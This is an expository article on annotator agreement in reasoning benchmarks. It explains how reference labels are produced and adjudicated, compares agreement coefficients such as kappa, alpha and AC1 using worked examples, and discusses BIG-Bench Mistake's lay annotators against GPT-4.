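# Annotator agreement and annotator pay in benchmarks of model reasoning

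## What annotators do when a reasoning benchmark is built

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of problems and a way of scoring answers, used to measure how well a language model handles questions that take several steps to solve, such as proofs, word problems and logic puzzles. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides the model's work on a problem into three parts. The query is everything the model receives, the reasoning trace is the series of steps it writes, and the answer comes at the end of the trace. To score the model, researchers compare its output with a reference label, the judgement that the benchmark's builders have settled on as correct. Most reference labels come from annotators, the people who write, check or judge the items of a dataset. An item is whatever an annotator judges at one time (a question, an answer, a reasoning step, a pair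 of answers), and a label is the recorded judgement.

When an item's answer is a number, software can judge a response by comparing it with a stored answer. Proof assistants such as Lean can verify every inference in a mathematical proof, although *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) notes that the cost of preparing material in that form keeps datasets small. For numerical items, though, somebody has to supply the stored answer, and a correct number is weak evidence of correct reasoning. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts reviewed model solutions that ended in the correct answer and found a wrong step in 51.8% of those from the hardest problem set.

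Language models now also do some of the grading. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that an automatic grader's average scores for 14 models on written proofs correlated at 0.93 or better with human experts' scores, but it still recommends human checks on individual grades. The automatic grader was itself evaluated against the human grades, so it still matters who gave them.

### Four kinds of work

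Some annotators write questions and their answers. For *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) asked research mathematicians for problems from their own fields. One problem is to find a formula that counts a certain family of graphs. It comes with follow-up questions about particular sizes, each with a single numerical answer that a program can mark.

To check an answer, an annotator works through a question that someone else wrote, and the team compares the result with the stored answer. For example, the question might be how many days lie between two appointments in a long chat log, with a stored answer of 12. For *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over long texts, three annotators answered each of 200 questions without seeing the stored answer, and the team then compared the majority's answer with the stored one.

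Other annotators mark the first wrong step in a reasoning trace. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) had people read traces one step at a time until they found an error. In one trace, a model was sorting four words alphabetically and dropped "hypochlorite" from the list at the fourth step. The label is step 4, even though the final list was complete and in the right order. Annotators stop at the first error because it is unclear whether later steps count as correct. Zheng and colleagues explain that if a solution finds x = 2 when x is really 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but still rely on the wrong value.

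Annotators also rate or compare free-form answers, such as proofs and reports, for which no single correct text exists. Gonzalez and colleagues had experts grade proofs on a six-value scale from 0 to 1, with 0.25 for a fundamental logical failure and 0.9 for a lapse in exposition. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, asked professionals to rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work from their own occupation. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

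### From an item to its reference label

Suppose a team wants annotators to mark first wrong steps, and one item is this invented proof that 97 is a prime number:

1. Any composite number has a prime factor no greater than its square root, and the square root of 97 is below 10.
2. 97 is odd, its digits add up to 16, and it does not end in 0 or 5, so 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it.
3. Therefore 97 is prime.

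The conclusion is true, but step 3 does not follow from the earlier steps because the trace includes no test of 7, the only other prime below 10.

The team first writes guidelines, and it matters who writes them because the writers have to decide what counts as an error. Zheng and colleagues counted a step as wrong if it lacked a necessary justification, which makes step 3 the first wrong step. A team that counted only false statements would have to pass the whole trace, since each statement in it is true on its own.

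The next step is to recruit annotators. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers about their annotation projects. All ten described the choice of annotators as a key decision, and seven said that constraints such as cost and time kept them from regularly using experts. Published benchmarks vary widely in the expertise they require. Tyen and colleagues used annotators with no expertise in the subject, on tasks they had picked partly because mistakes in them are unambiguous. For the logic questions in *LSR-Ben* (2026), a commercial annotation company recruited people with a bachelor's degree. Zheng and colleagues wanted doctoral-level mathematicians. It is not obvious which way expertise would push the label for the proof about 97. A casual reader may overlook the missing division by 7, while a number theorist will notice it but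 may decide that the step is too trivial to write down.

Many teams give applicants a qualification test. *OMIBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad problems that involve several images, required applicants to match an expert answer key on at least 80% of 30 practice items. A test like this removes people who cannot do the work, but it can also remove capable people who judge errors by a different standard from the experts. If the key counts every skipped check as an error, a capable annotator who accepts small gaps will fail.

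Three annotators who passed the test now label the item independently. Suppose two mark step 3 and one finds no error. Tyen and colleagues would take the majority label, step 3. Zheng and colleagues required three matching labels, so they would add a fourth annotator and, if necessary, a fifth, and discard the item if there were still not three matching labels. There would be no majority if one annotator marked step 2, reasoning that the test for 7 belonged there, another marked step 3 and the third found no error. The LSR-Ben team checks such an item again and discards it if the disagreement remains. In *ReportLogic* (2026), where annotators compare long reports, an expert settles such disagreements. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), pairs of experts discussed their differing grades until they agreed on one.

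Adjudication, which means settling a disagreement through a further judge or a discussion, relies heavily on very few people. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) sent 834 passages from chatbot answers to medical questions, nearly all of them in dispute, to both medical professionals and fact-checkers. The two groups gave the same verdict about 73% of the time. In 18% of cases only the medical professional found an error, and in 9% only the fact-checker did. A team that hired just one of these groups would have published noticeably different labels.

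Zheng and colleagues dropped about 30% of their solutions and kept only those on which three experts could agree, so the finished benchmark looks less open to dispute than the original set. Even among the solutions they kept from the hardest problem set, the first three annotators were unanimous on only 47.8% of the faulty ones.

### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose instead that all three annotators had passed the proof about 97. Their agreement would be perfect, but under a guideline that counts missing justifications, all three would be wrong. Agreement is how far annotators match each other, while accuracy is how far they match the truth. Benchmark builders can measure agreement by giving the same item to several people. To measure accuracy, they would need the right label for every item beforehand, in which case, as Harvey and colleagues observe, they would not need annotators. A common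 substitute is a small set of "gold" labels, often from experts. These are useful, but they are also people's judgements, so comparing annotators with them still measures agreement, though with people the team trusts more. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for chance matches, but they also measure agreement rather than accuracy.

Cecil and Freedman's medical data give an idea of how large the gap can be. Pairs of first-pass annotators gave the same verdict on a passage about 85% of the time, mostly "no error". A language model then flagged 389 passages in which the annotators had found nothing, and adjudicators examined these and the passages on which annotators had disagreed. Measured against labels that included the medical professionals' verdicts, a single first-pass annotator had caught 21% of the errors. The adjudicators read comments from the model and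 the annotators before giving a final verdict, so a persuasive wrong comment could have swayed them. But they had already found an error in 65% of cases before reading any comments, so undue influence probably explains only a small part of the result.

Whether a majority vote helps depends on whether annotators make the same mistakes. For *ChemExplain* (2026), eight chemists answered 600 questions without seeing the source paper. On average, each chemist chose the labelled answer 73.3% of the time, but at least five of the eight chose it on 94.0% of the questions. On 321 of the 414 questions that two or three chemists got wrong, they picked different wrong options. A majority vote corrects scattered mistakes like these, but not a mistake that most annotators share, such as overlooking the missing test for 7.

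Two panels can also each be consistent but differ from one another. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares two panels that rated the same items. Their average ratings had reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83, where 1 would be perfect consistency. The same automatic judge looked strongly validated against one panel and uncorrelated with the other. The comparison does not show which panel was right, if either was.

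### Why annotators disagree

Labels can differ for broadly three reasons, and any of them could apply to the proof about 97. First, an annotator may make a mistake. If she is tired and reads too fast, she may miss a gap that she would concede at once if a colleague pointed to it. Second, the item or the guidelines may be unclear. If the guidelines don't mention missing checks, two careful annotators can read them in opposite ways. Third, the annotators may judge the proof differently. Both may accept that leaving out a necessary justification is an error, but one thinks the division by 7 has to be on the page and the other thinks any reader can do it in her head.

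Harvey and colleagues use a finer scheme that separates vague instructions from items that do not contain enough information to settle the label. They sort the causes because each needs a different fix. Retraining may reduce slips, but the team has to rewrite a vague guideline. A stricter guideline can also suppress a real difference of judgement. If the team ruled that a proof must test every prime explicitly, agreement on the proof about 97 would go up, but only because the team had decided the matter in advance.

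Published data contain real differences of judgement. Lee and Hockenmaier cite the step "A part of something is present in that something", which one dataset records as necessary to an argument and another as unnecessary. Other cases are harder to classify. When several mathematicians graded the same model proofs for Schmitt and colleagues, they agreed in 93.7% of comparisons on whether the end result was correct, but in only 66.7% on whether the proof contained incorrect logic. Schmitt and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to the subjectivity of diagnosing errors. They also found that some graders had marked a solution as incorrect because they did not know that a theorem it cited exists and applies. This is closer to a slip than to a difference of judgement, though more care would not have prevented it.

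The labels alone rarely show which reason applies, and Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that their design cannot separate mistakes from disagreement. It helps to go back to the annotators. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators explained each label in writing and later reviewed all the explanations for the item, including their own. The paper counts a label as an error if none of the people who gave it still stand by their explanations. A simpler check is to give the same annotator the same item twice, since a settled opinion should recur more reliably than a slip. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported doing this.

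Teams can also review the items themselves. In the RECON check, the majority of annotators contradicted the stored answer on 8 questions and was unsure on another 19. Adjudicators reviewed all 27 and found none of the stored answers wrong. Before testing any model, the team reworded the seven questions that at least two of their three annotators had flagged as ambiguous. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a statistical alternative that splits the variation in labels into item difficulty, the stable tendencies of individual annotators, and patterns of agreement or disagreement between particular annotators. In its case study, disagreement came largely from these tendencies and patterns, and less from random noise.

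Most benchmarks still need one label per item. Three of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed some of their items were ambiguous, but needed a single label for each because of how they planned to use the data.

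## How agreement between annotators is calculated

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the number of items with matching labels divided by the number of items that both annotators labelled. For example, two annotators, Ana and Ben, each label the same 100 steps from model solutions as "correct" or "wrong". They agree that 45 steps are correct and another 45 are wrong. Of the remaining ten, Ana alone marks five as wrong and Ben alone marks the other five as wrong. They agree on 90 of the 100 steps, so raw agreement is 0.90.

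A raw agreement of 0.90 is more impressive if the annotators would rarely have matched by chance. Two annotators who choose labels at random will match on about half of the steps if there are two labels, and on about a fifth if there are five. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object to raw agreement partly for this reason. A given level of agreement gets harder to reach as the number of labels grows. Raw agreement also has no usable zero, since annotators who work separately will hardly ever disagree on every item.

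An early correction for chance, the S coefficient of 1954, assumes that random labels would be spread evenly over all the options on the form. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) gives it as S = 1 − k(1 − Pₒ)/(k − 1), where k is the number of options and Pₒ is raw agreement. For Ana and Ben, S is 0.80. If the form had offered three more options that neither of them used, S would have been 0.875 for the same labels.

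### Cohen's kappa

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed estimating chance agreement from the labels that annotators actually use. His coefficient is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₑ is chance agreement, the share of steps on which we would expect the annotators to match if both kept their own label frequencies but assigned the labels without looking at the steps. Ana and Ben each labeled half of the steps "correct". By chance they would both say "correct" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the steps and both say "wrong" on another 0.25, so Pₑ is 0.50. Their actual agreement was 0.40 above chance, and the maximum possible was 0.50 above chance, so kappa is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80.

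A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. Kappa is suitable when two annotators both label every item and the labels have no order, such as "correct" and "wrong" or the names of error types.

### More annotators, missing labels and scales

For three or more annotators, many teams use a coefficient that Joseph Fleiss published in 1971. It counts matching pairs. If n annotators label each item, and nᵢⱼ of them give item i the label j, the agreement on that item is

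Pᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Fleiss' kappa uses Pᵢ, the share of annotator pairs that agree on item i. If two of three annotators call a step correct and the third calls it wrong, one of the three pairs agrees, so Pᵢ is 1/3. Pₒ is the average of Pᵢ over all items, and Pₑ is the sum of the squared frequencies of each label across all annotators. Kappa is then (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), as in Cohen's formula. Suppose three annotators all mark 70 steps correct, all mark 10 wrong, and split two to one for "correct" on another 20. Then Pₒ is 0.87, Pₑ is 0.72 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.52. The formula requires the same number of labels on every item.

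Papers report both unanimity and agreement between pairs of annotators, which is a less strict measure. On one set of faulty solutions, Zheng and colleagues' first three annotators were unanimous only 47.8% of the time. The share of matching pairs must therefore be between 48% and 65%, depending on how many of the other solutions had two matching labels out of three.

Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement:

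α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected from randomly shuffling all the labels among the items. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through a case in which two judges label ten items 0 or 1 and match on six, so Dₒ is 0.4. The judges gave fourteen 0s and six 1s, and two labels drawn at random from those 20 differ 44.2% of the time (2 × 14 × 6 divided by 20 × 19). Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442, or 0.095. It is this low because shuffled labels would match almost as often as the judges' labels did.

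Alpha works for any number of annotators, even when some labels are missing. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four people label twelve items and leave 7 of the 48 cells empty. An item with three labels still provides three pairs to compare, and the calculation excludes only items with a single label.

Alpha can also count near misses as smaller disagreements. The labels in that example are the numbers 1 to 5. Alpha is 0.743 if they are treated as names, so that 1 against 2 is as bad as 1 against 5. It is 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as points on a numerical scale, where disagreement grows with the square of the gap. The choice can matter much more than this. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people read newspaper articles about an election and rated the challenger's prospects on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Most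 disagreements were one point apart. Alpha was 0.76 with the points in order and 0.48 with the points as unordered names, so a paper that reports alpha also has to state which version it used.

Cohen later added a weighted kappa, which gives two annotators partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale. The six-value scale on which Gonzalez and colleagues' experts graded proofs would suit either weighted kappa or alpha, because a grader who gives 0.9 and one who gives 1 nearly agree. Weighted coefficients like alpha depend on someone's decision about how bad each disagreement is. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, argue that these coefficients suit many annotation tasks better than plain kappas, but concede that their values are even harder to interpret.

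The intraclass correlation coefficient, a common measure of agreement for numerical scores, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. Some versions of it, and all ordinary correlations, are unaffected by a constant gap between graders. If Ben always gives two points fewer than Ana, their scores correlate perfectly but never match. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) suggests also reporting the average size of the gap, which in this example would be two points.

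| Measure | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Two annotators at a time, unordered labels |
| Cohen's kappa | Two annotators who both label every item, unordered labels |
| Weighted kappa | Two annotators who both label every item, ordered labels |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more annotators, the same number of labels on every item, unordered labels |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more annotators, gaps allowed, labels of any kind |
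| Intraclass correlation | Two or more annotators, numerical scores |

### When one label is rare

A good model gets few steps wrong. Suppose Ana and Ben label another 100 steps, this time from better solutions. They both label 88 steps "correct" and 2 "wrong", and each again labels "wrong" five steps that the other labels "correct". Raw agreement is still 0.90. But each annotator now uses "correct" 93 times, so chance agreement is 0.93² + 0.07² = 0.87. Their agreement exceeds chance by only 0.03 out of a possible 0.13, so kappa falls to 0.23.

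| | Half the steps wrong | Few steps wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both "correct" | 45 | 88 |
| Both "wrong" | 45 | 2 |
| Only Ana "wrong" | 5 | 5 |
| Only Ben "wrong" | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Gwet's AC1 (explained below) | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The two columns are invented, but real label frequencies can differ just as much, even for the same data. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier audits of BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. One audit counted 6.9% of the reference labels it sampled from the development set as wrong, and another counted 50.1%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the wide spread of such rates to differences in method and in the definition of an error. Two auditors who agreed on 90% of labels could have a kappa near 0.23 at the first error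 rate and near 0.80 at the second.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of how AI agents respond to false accusations. Two reviewers independently decided whether each of 365 tasks was fit for release. They agreed on 340 (93.2%), and kappa was 0.64, which implies that chance agreement was about 0.81. Chance agreement would be that high if each reviewer gave the more common verdict, presumably approval, on about 89% of the tasks.

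Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault in kappa. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, call it a paradox that biases the estimate. To see why, suppose two annotators each have an independent 5% chance of mislabeling any step. Their kappa will be about 0.81 if half of the steps are wrong, but about 0.29 if one step in forty is wrong, even though their error rate is the same.

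The defence of kappa is that agreement on a lopsided sample is weak evidence. In the second sample, Ana marked seven steps as wrong and Ben confirmed only two of them. That should worry anyone who wants to use their labels to find errors, even though both annotators passed 88 other steps. If Ben had skipped the reading and passed all 100 steps, his raw agreement with Ana would have risen to 0.93, while kappa would have dropped to 0. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* counts the ability to make this kind of distinction in kappa's favour, and gives an example in which one pair of observers has a kappa of 0.37 and two other pairs have 0.00.

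The best-known proposed remedy is AC1, a coefficient from the statistician Kilem Gwet. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, which *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* gives in a form equivalent to

Pₑ = Σⱼ πⱼ(1 − πⱼ) / (k − 1)

where πⱼ is the pooled frequency of label j and k is the number of labels. With two labels this comes to 2π(1 − π). It peaks at 0.5 when the labels are equally common and shrinks towards zero as one of them takes over, whereas chance agreement in kappa grows towards 1. For Ana and Ben's second sample the chance term is 0.13 instead of 0.87, and AC1 is 0.89. Gwet's argument, as *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports it, is that chance agreement should never exceed 0.5 and that kappa's way of computing it is wrong. There is something to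 this, because competent annotators don't guess their way through the easy steps. But the annotator who passes everything unread would get an AC1 of 0.92 with Ana, which seems a worse failure than the one AC1 was meant to fix.

The coefficients can differ greatly on the same ratings. For *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two annotators rated model-written evidence and justifications for German claims on six dimensions. Alpha averaged 0.157, while AC2, the version of AC1 for ordered scales, averaged 0.764. The paper attributes the low alphas to scores bunched in a narrow range and notes that the two annotators' scores differed only slightly. The disagreements probably were small, but the ratings give little evidence that the annotators could tell better outputs from worse ones, since a pair who gave every output roughly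 the same high score would produce a similar pattern.

When a benchmark is meant to locate errors, a low kappa on a lopsided sample should be taken seriously, and switching to AC1 mostly hides the problem. Reporting agreement on each label alongside kappa is more informative. In the second sample, annotators agree with 95% of each other's "correct" labels but only 29% of each other's "wrong" labels. In the first sample, both figures are 90%. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which compares language models as annotators, sensibly reports alpha, kappa and raw agreement together, because one label dominates in some of its settings.

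Hayes and Krippendorff also object that systematic disagreement can raise Cohen's kappa. If all ten disagreements in the second sample were steps that Ben marked and Ana passed, Ben would plainly be stricter than Ana, yet kappa would rise from 0.23 to 0.26. It would rise because Cohen's formula computes chance agreement from each annotator's own label frequencies, and the more those differ, the lower chance agreement is. Alpha pools the frequencies and would stay at 0.24. Fleiss' kappa also pools them, since despite its name it extends an older coefficient, Scott's pi, rather than Cohen's kappa. Alpha and Cohen's kappa are nearly equal only when the two annotators have the same label frequencies, although James describes them as equivalent for two annotators with complete, unordered labels.

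### What counts as one item

A team can compare annotators' labels for reasoning traces at several levels, and the choice of level can change the agreement figure more than the choice of coefficient. For example, in a trace with ten steps, Ana marks step 4 as the first wrong step and Ben marks step 6. They agree that the trace contains an error but disagree about where it starts. Their labels for the type of error are hardly comparable, because they refer to different steps.

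Agreement on individual steps is harder to count, because annotators in many projects stop at the first error. Suppose Ana and Ben check a ten-step solution, and Ana finds the first error at step 4 while Ben finds it at step 6. Both have labelled steps 1 to 4, and they agree on three of them. If the team's software fills in every unread step as "correct", they agree on eight of the ten steps, including four that neither has read.

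The differences persist over a larger set. Suppose the two annotators label 100 such traces, with error positions kept artificially neat to make the arithmetic easy to check. Both find no error in 40 traces. In 10, only one of them finds an error, always at step 5, and Ana is that annotator in five of these. In 34, both mark step 5. In the other 16, one marks step 4 and the other marks step 6, with Ana marking the earlier step in eight. In the 34 traces where they mark the same step, each also names one of three equally common types of error, and they name the same type in 24.

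| What the team compares | Matches | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the trace has an error | 90 of 100 traces | 90% | 0.80 |
| The first wrong step, or "none" | 74 of 100 traces | 74% | 0.59 |
| Each step that both read | 658 of 684 steps | 96% | 0.70 |
| Every step, with unread steps filled in as "correct" | 958 of 1,000 steps | 96% | 0.60 |
| Type of error, where both marked the same step | 24 of 34 traces | 71% | 0.56 |

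Agreement on this set of labels could be reported as 96% or 74%, depending on what is counted. Raw agreement is highest when it is calculated over the steps that both annotators read, but most of these are steps that nobody would dispute. A trace can add up to ten matches on "correct" but at most one on "wrong", because at least one annotator stops at the first step marked wrong. Cutting the solutions into shorter steps would raise raw agreement further, since it would mostly add undisputed steps. The percentage for error types also depends heavily on which traces are counted. The same 24 matches are 71% of the traces where both annotators marked the same step, but 48% of the 50 traces where both found an error.

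For most benchmarks of this kind, the first wrong step is the fairest unit because the benchmark will use that label to score models. A team might want to give credit for near misses, since step 4 against step 6 is a smaller disagreement than step 1 against step 10. Alpha allows this for traces in which both annotators found an error. But "no error" has no natural place on a scale of step numbers, so the team has to report agreement on whether a trace contains an error separately. Krippendorff makes a similar separation in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* for people who mark passages in texts. He defines one coefficient for whether they mark the same stretches of text and others for how they label them.

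### How precise the figure is

An agreement figure from a sample of items is an estimate, and another sample would have given a somewhat different one. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the figure that the team would get from the whole dataset. One way to calculate it is the bootstrap, in which a computer draws items at random from the double-labelled sample, with repeats allowed, until it has a new sample of the same size. It then recalculates the coefficient, repeats both steps thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Formulas for large samples can also be used, and they give the intervals for kappa below.

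Suppose a team has 2,000 labelled steps and has double-labelled 40 of them. Both annotators say "correct" on 18 steps and "wrong" on another 18. They disagree on the other four, with each annotator saying "correct" on two. Kappa is 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.61 to 0.99. With 100 double-labelled steps in the same proportions, the interval would run from 0.68 to 0.92, and with 1,000, from 0.76 to 0.84. To halve the width of the interval, a team needs about four times as many double-labelled steps.

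Kappa is much less certain when one label is rare. In Ana and Ben's second sample of 100 steps, where kappa is 0.23, the interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.56. The estimate depends heavily on the two steps that both marked as wrong. If they had both marked one of those two as correct, kappa would have been 0.11, and if they had both marked one more step as wrong, it would have been 0.32.

Published samples are often this small. In *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of what models do when a tool contradicts their memory, two annotators chose the best of four kinds of response in 100 scenarios. The paper reports a kappa of 0.785 without a confidence interval. The interval would be about 0.69 to 0.88 if the four kinds were equally common, and wider otherwise. For Mao and colleagues' 365 decisions, the interval around the kappa of 0.64 is roughly 0.51 to 0.77.

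These calculations assume that the items are independent, but steps from the same trace are not. An annotator who misunderstands a problem will probably misjudge several of its steps, so 100 steps from ten traces provide less information than 100 steps from 100 traces. Resampling whole traces corrects for this. Varlamov and colleagues similarly resample whole questions for their models' scores. In their example of 40 newspaper articles, Hayes and Krippendorff report an alpha of 0.76 with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. That interval is probably too narrow, because they resampled pairs of ratings, and the pairs from one article share the same few ratings.

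### "Substantial" agreement and other words

Papers often describe kappa values in words. The usual labels come from a 1977 article by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who called values from 0 to 0.20 slight, then fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. They set the boundaries so that they could discuss an example, gave no evidence for them and called them arbitrary. The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* prints their scale beside a later adaptation by Douglas Altman, in which "substantial" becomes "good" and "slight" becomes "poor". It adds that what counts as good agreement depends on the purpose of the assessment.

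People often cite a stricter pair of limits from Krippendorff as pass marks. Statistics How To's *Krippendorff’s Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes him as saying that it is customary to require an alpha of at least 0.800, and that 0.667 is the lowest conceivable limit for tentative conclusions. But Krippendorff thinks the minimum should depend on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be, and he and Hayes leave it to the researcher to set. For their newspaper ratings, they estimate a 95% probability that the true alpha is below 0.80 and about a 1% probability that it is below 0.70. The ratings are therefore probably too unreliable for a purpose that requires 0.80, but acceptable for one that requires 0.70. Krippendorff and Hayes also reject the common practice of testing whether agreement is significantly better than chance, because labels can pass that test and still be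 far too unreliable to use.

Another problem with fixed cut-offs is that the same number means different things for different coefficients and samples. In the study of personality disorder diagnoses that compared kappa with AC1, one pair of clinicians had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for the same diagnoses, so their agreement was "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* says that kappa and AC1 values cannot be compared and that Landis and Koch's words are inappropriate for AC1. Ana and Ben's agreement also drops from "substantial" to "fair" when errors become rare. James cites a review of 591 language datasets which found that many papers report kappas without considering label imbalance, sample size or the annotators' expertise. He also cites a proposal to replace the universal threshold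 with repeating the annotation and comparing the results. That would be more informative than any of Landis and Koch's words, but it means paying for the annotation twice.

### What a report has to state

A sentence such as "annotators reached a kappa of 0.75" is nearly uninterpretable on its own. The reader needs to know the unit of annotation, including how the team handled any steps in a reasoning trace that one or both annotators never read. The reader also needs the label frequencies, which are easiest to supply by printing the full table of each annotator's labels, so that anyone can calculate whichever coefficient they prefer. The number of double-labelled items and the confidence interval are needed too, along with how the team chose those items, because agreement on a pilot batch of easy problems may not carry over to the rest of the dataset. Hayes and Krippendorff ask for a random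 or nearly random sample.

When items fall into distinct kinds, a single figure may also average very different results for each kind. In *RideWay*, Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two AI agents had booked a ride more efficiently. The annotators agreed least on pairs in which the agents differed only in how often they had called software tools. A score based on their judgements predicted new human choices 78.7% of the time overall, but did no better than chance on those pairs.

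Finally, the report has to state whether the figure was calculated before or after adjudication. Krippendorff's guidance for ATLAS.ti requires annotators to work from the same written instructions without talking to each other. He warns that if they discuss how to read the instructions, or settle doubtful cases by consensus, agreement looks deceptively high and no longer indicates whether other people could reproduce the labels. If Ana and Ben discussed their ten disputed steps and settled on a label for each, the labels might well improve, but a raw agreement of 1.00 calculated afterwards would show only that they had resolved their disagreements. Dropping the ten steps from the dataset would also produce 1.00.

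## Who is recruited to judge reasoning, and how expertise changes the labels

The people who look for errors in reasoning traces range from annotators with no training in the subject to mathematicians with doctorates. Agreement figures are often the most visible evidence of how reliable these annotators were. The annotators with no training have the highest figures by a wide margin, but this reflects the traces they read more than how well they judged them.

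### Annotators without expertise

BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset that Tyen and colleagues released in 2023, is the best case for using lay annotators. It consists of 2,186 traces in which PaLM 2, a Google language model, tried to solve five kinds of puzzle: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swapped them, working out the order of objects from clues, evaluating arithmetic expressions, and closing strings of brackets in the right order. Tyen and colleagues chose these tasks because the mistakes would be unambiguous and people could find them without expertise, and because PaLM 2 was bad at the tasks, so its traces would contain plenty of mistakes.

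A program labelled most of the bracket traces. For each of the other four tasks, the team sampled 300 traces, 255 (85%) of which ended in a wrong answer. Human annotation was expensive, and this mix gave annotators more mistakes to find. The team recruited annotators through its institution and gave them written guidelines. At least three annotators read each trace, and the majority label became the reference label.

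The team also removed some causes of disagreement in advance. The usual worked examples for the ordering puzzles use question marks as notation, and annotators struggled to tell whether a given question mark was a mistake, so the team replaced the notation with descriptions in words. Annotators could also click on a word to highlight it throughout the question and the trace, which helps them notice when a word has dropped out of a list.

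Agreement was almost perfect. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.979 for word sorting, 0.984 for arithmetic, 0.996 for the ordering puzzles and 0.998 for the swapped objects. Expected disagreement can be at most 1, so an alpha of 0.979 means pairs of annotators disagreed on at most 2.1% of units. The paper does not specify whether a unit is a whole trace or a single step.

Even so, the annotators may not have found every mistake. In the arithmetic sample, 255 traces ended in a wrong answer, but only 238 have a mistake marked in the reference labels. At least 17 traces therefore reached a wrong answer through steps that the majority of annotators had accepted. These may not be annotator errors. All the arithmetic traces began with the same incorrect step, which the team deleted before annotators saw them, and an answer counted as wrong unless it matched the stored one exactly. But the annotators could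 also have overlooked the same mistakes, and an alpha of 0.984 is compatible with either explanation. Zheng and colleagues and the *LSR-Ben* team discard any solution that has a wrong final answer and no labelled error. This keeps contradictions out of the benchmark but also removes some of the best evidence of what annotators miss.

### The comparison with GPT-4

Tyen and colleagues compared these alphas with the performance of GPT-4, which had the best overall result of the five models they tested. GPT-4 located the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.87% of traces. The researchers concluded that models struggled even with simple, unambiguous mistakes that people can find without specific expertise.

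Alpha measures agreement between annotators, so it would be fairer to score an additional annotator against the reference labels, as the team did with GPT-4. The paper does not report such a score. If pairs of annotators disagreed on at most about 2% of traces, an additional annotator would have matched the label on roughly 98%. The figure would be a little lower if the team calculated alpha over steps, because annotators can disagree at several steps in a trace. In either case, the gap to GPT-4 would still be very large.

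GPT-4's average also includes the bracket task, which has no human agreement figure. On the four tasks with human labels, the same prompt gives an average of 55.0%. Changing the prompt affects accuracy more than leaving out the bracket task does. When GPT-4 reasoned in writing before judging each step, its accuracy rose from 65% to 91% on the swapped objects but fell from 68% to 10% on the ordering puzzles. Any single percentage for GPT-4's ability is therefore rather arbitrary.

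A more serious concern is that the annotators saw the correct final answer, while the paper describes the models as receiving the trace. An annotator who sees that the trace's answer is wrong knows there is probably a mistake and keeps looking. *MR-Ben* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of flawed solutions in seven subjects, tested how much this kind of knowledge helps models. It gave them only incorrect solutions and compared how often they located the first error with and without being told that the solution was wrong. The hint raised the success rate of Llama3-70B, an open model, from 14.5% to 34.6%, but that of GPT-4-Turbo only from 40.9% to 41.6%. The correct answer is more informative than this hint, but it seems unlikely to account for a gap of 40 points.

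In 2023, people without expertise were much better than the best available models at finding mistakes in simple puzzles. This result doesn't show how the two would compare on harder reasoning, where the same people might have found very few of the mistakes.

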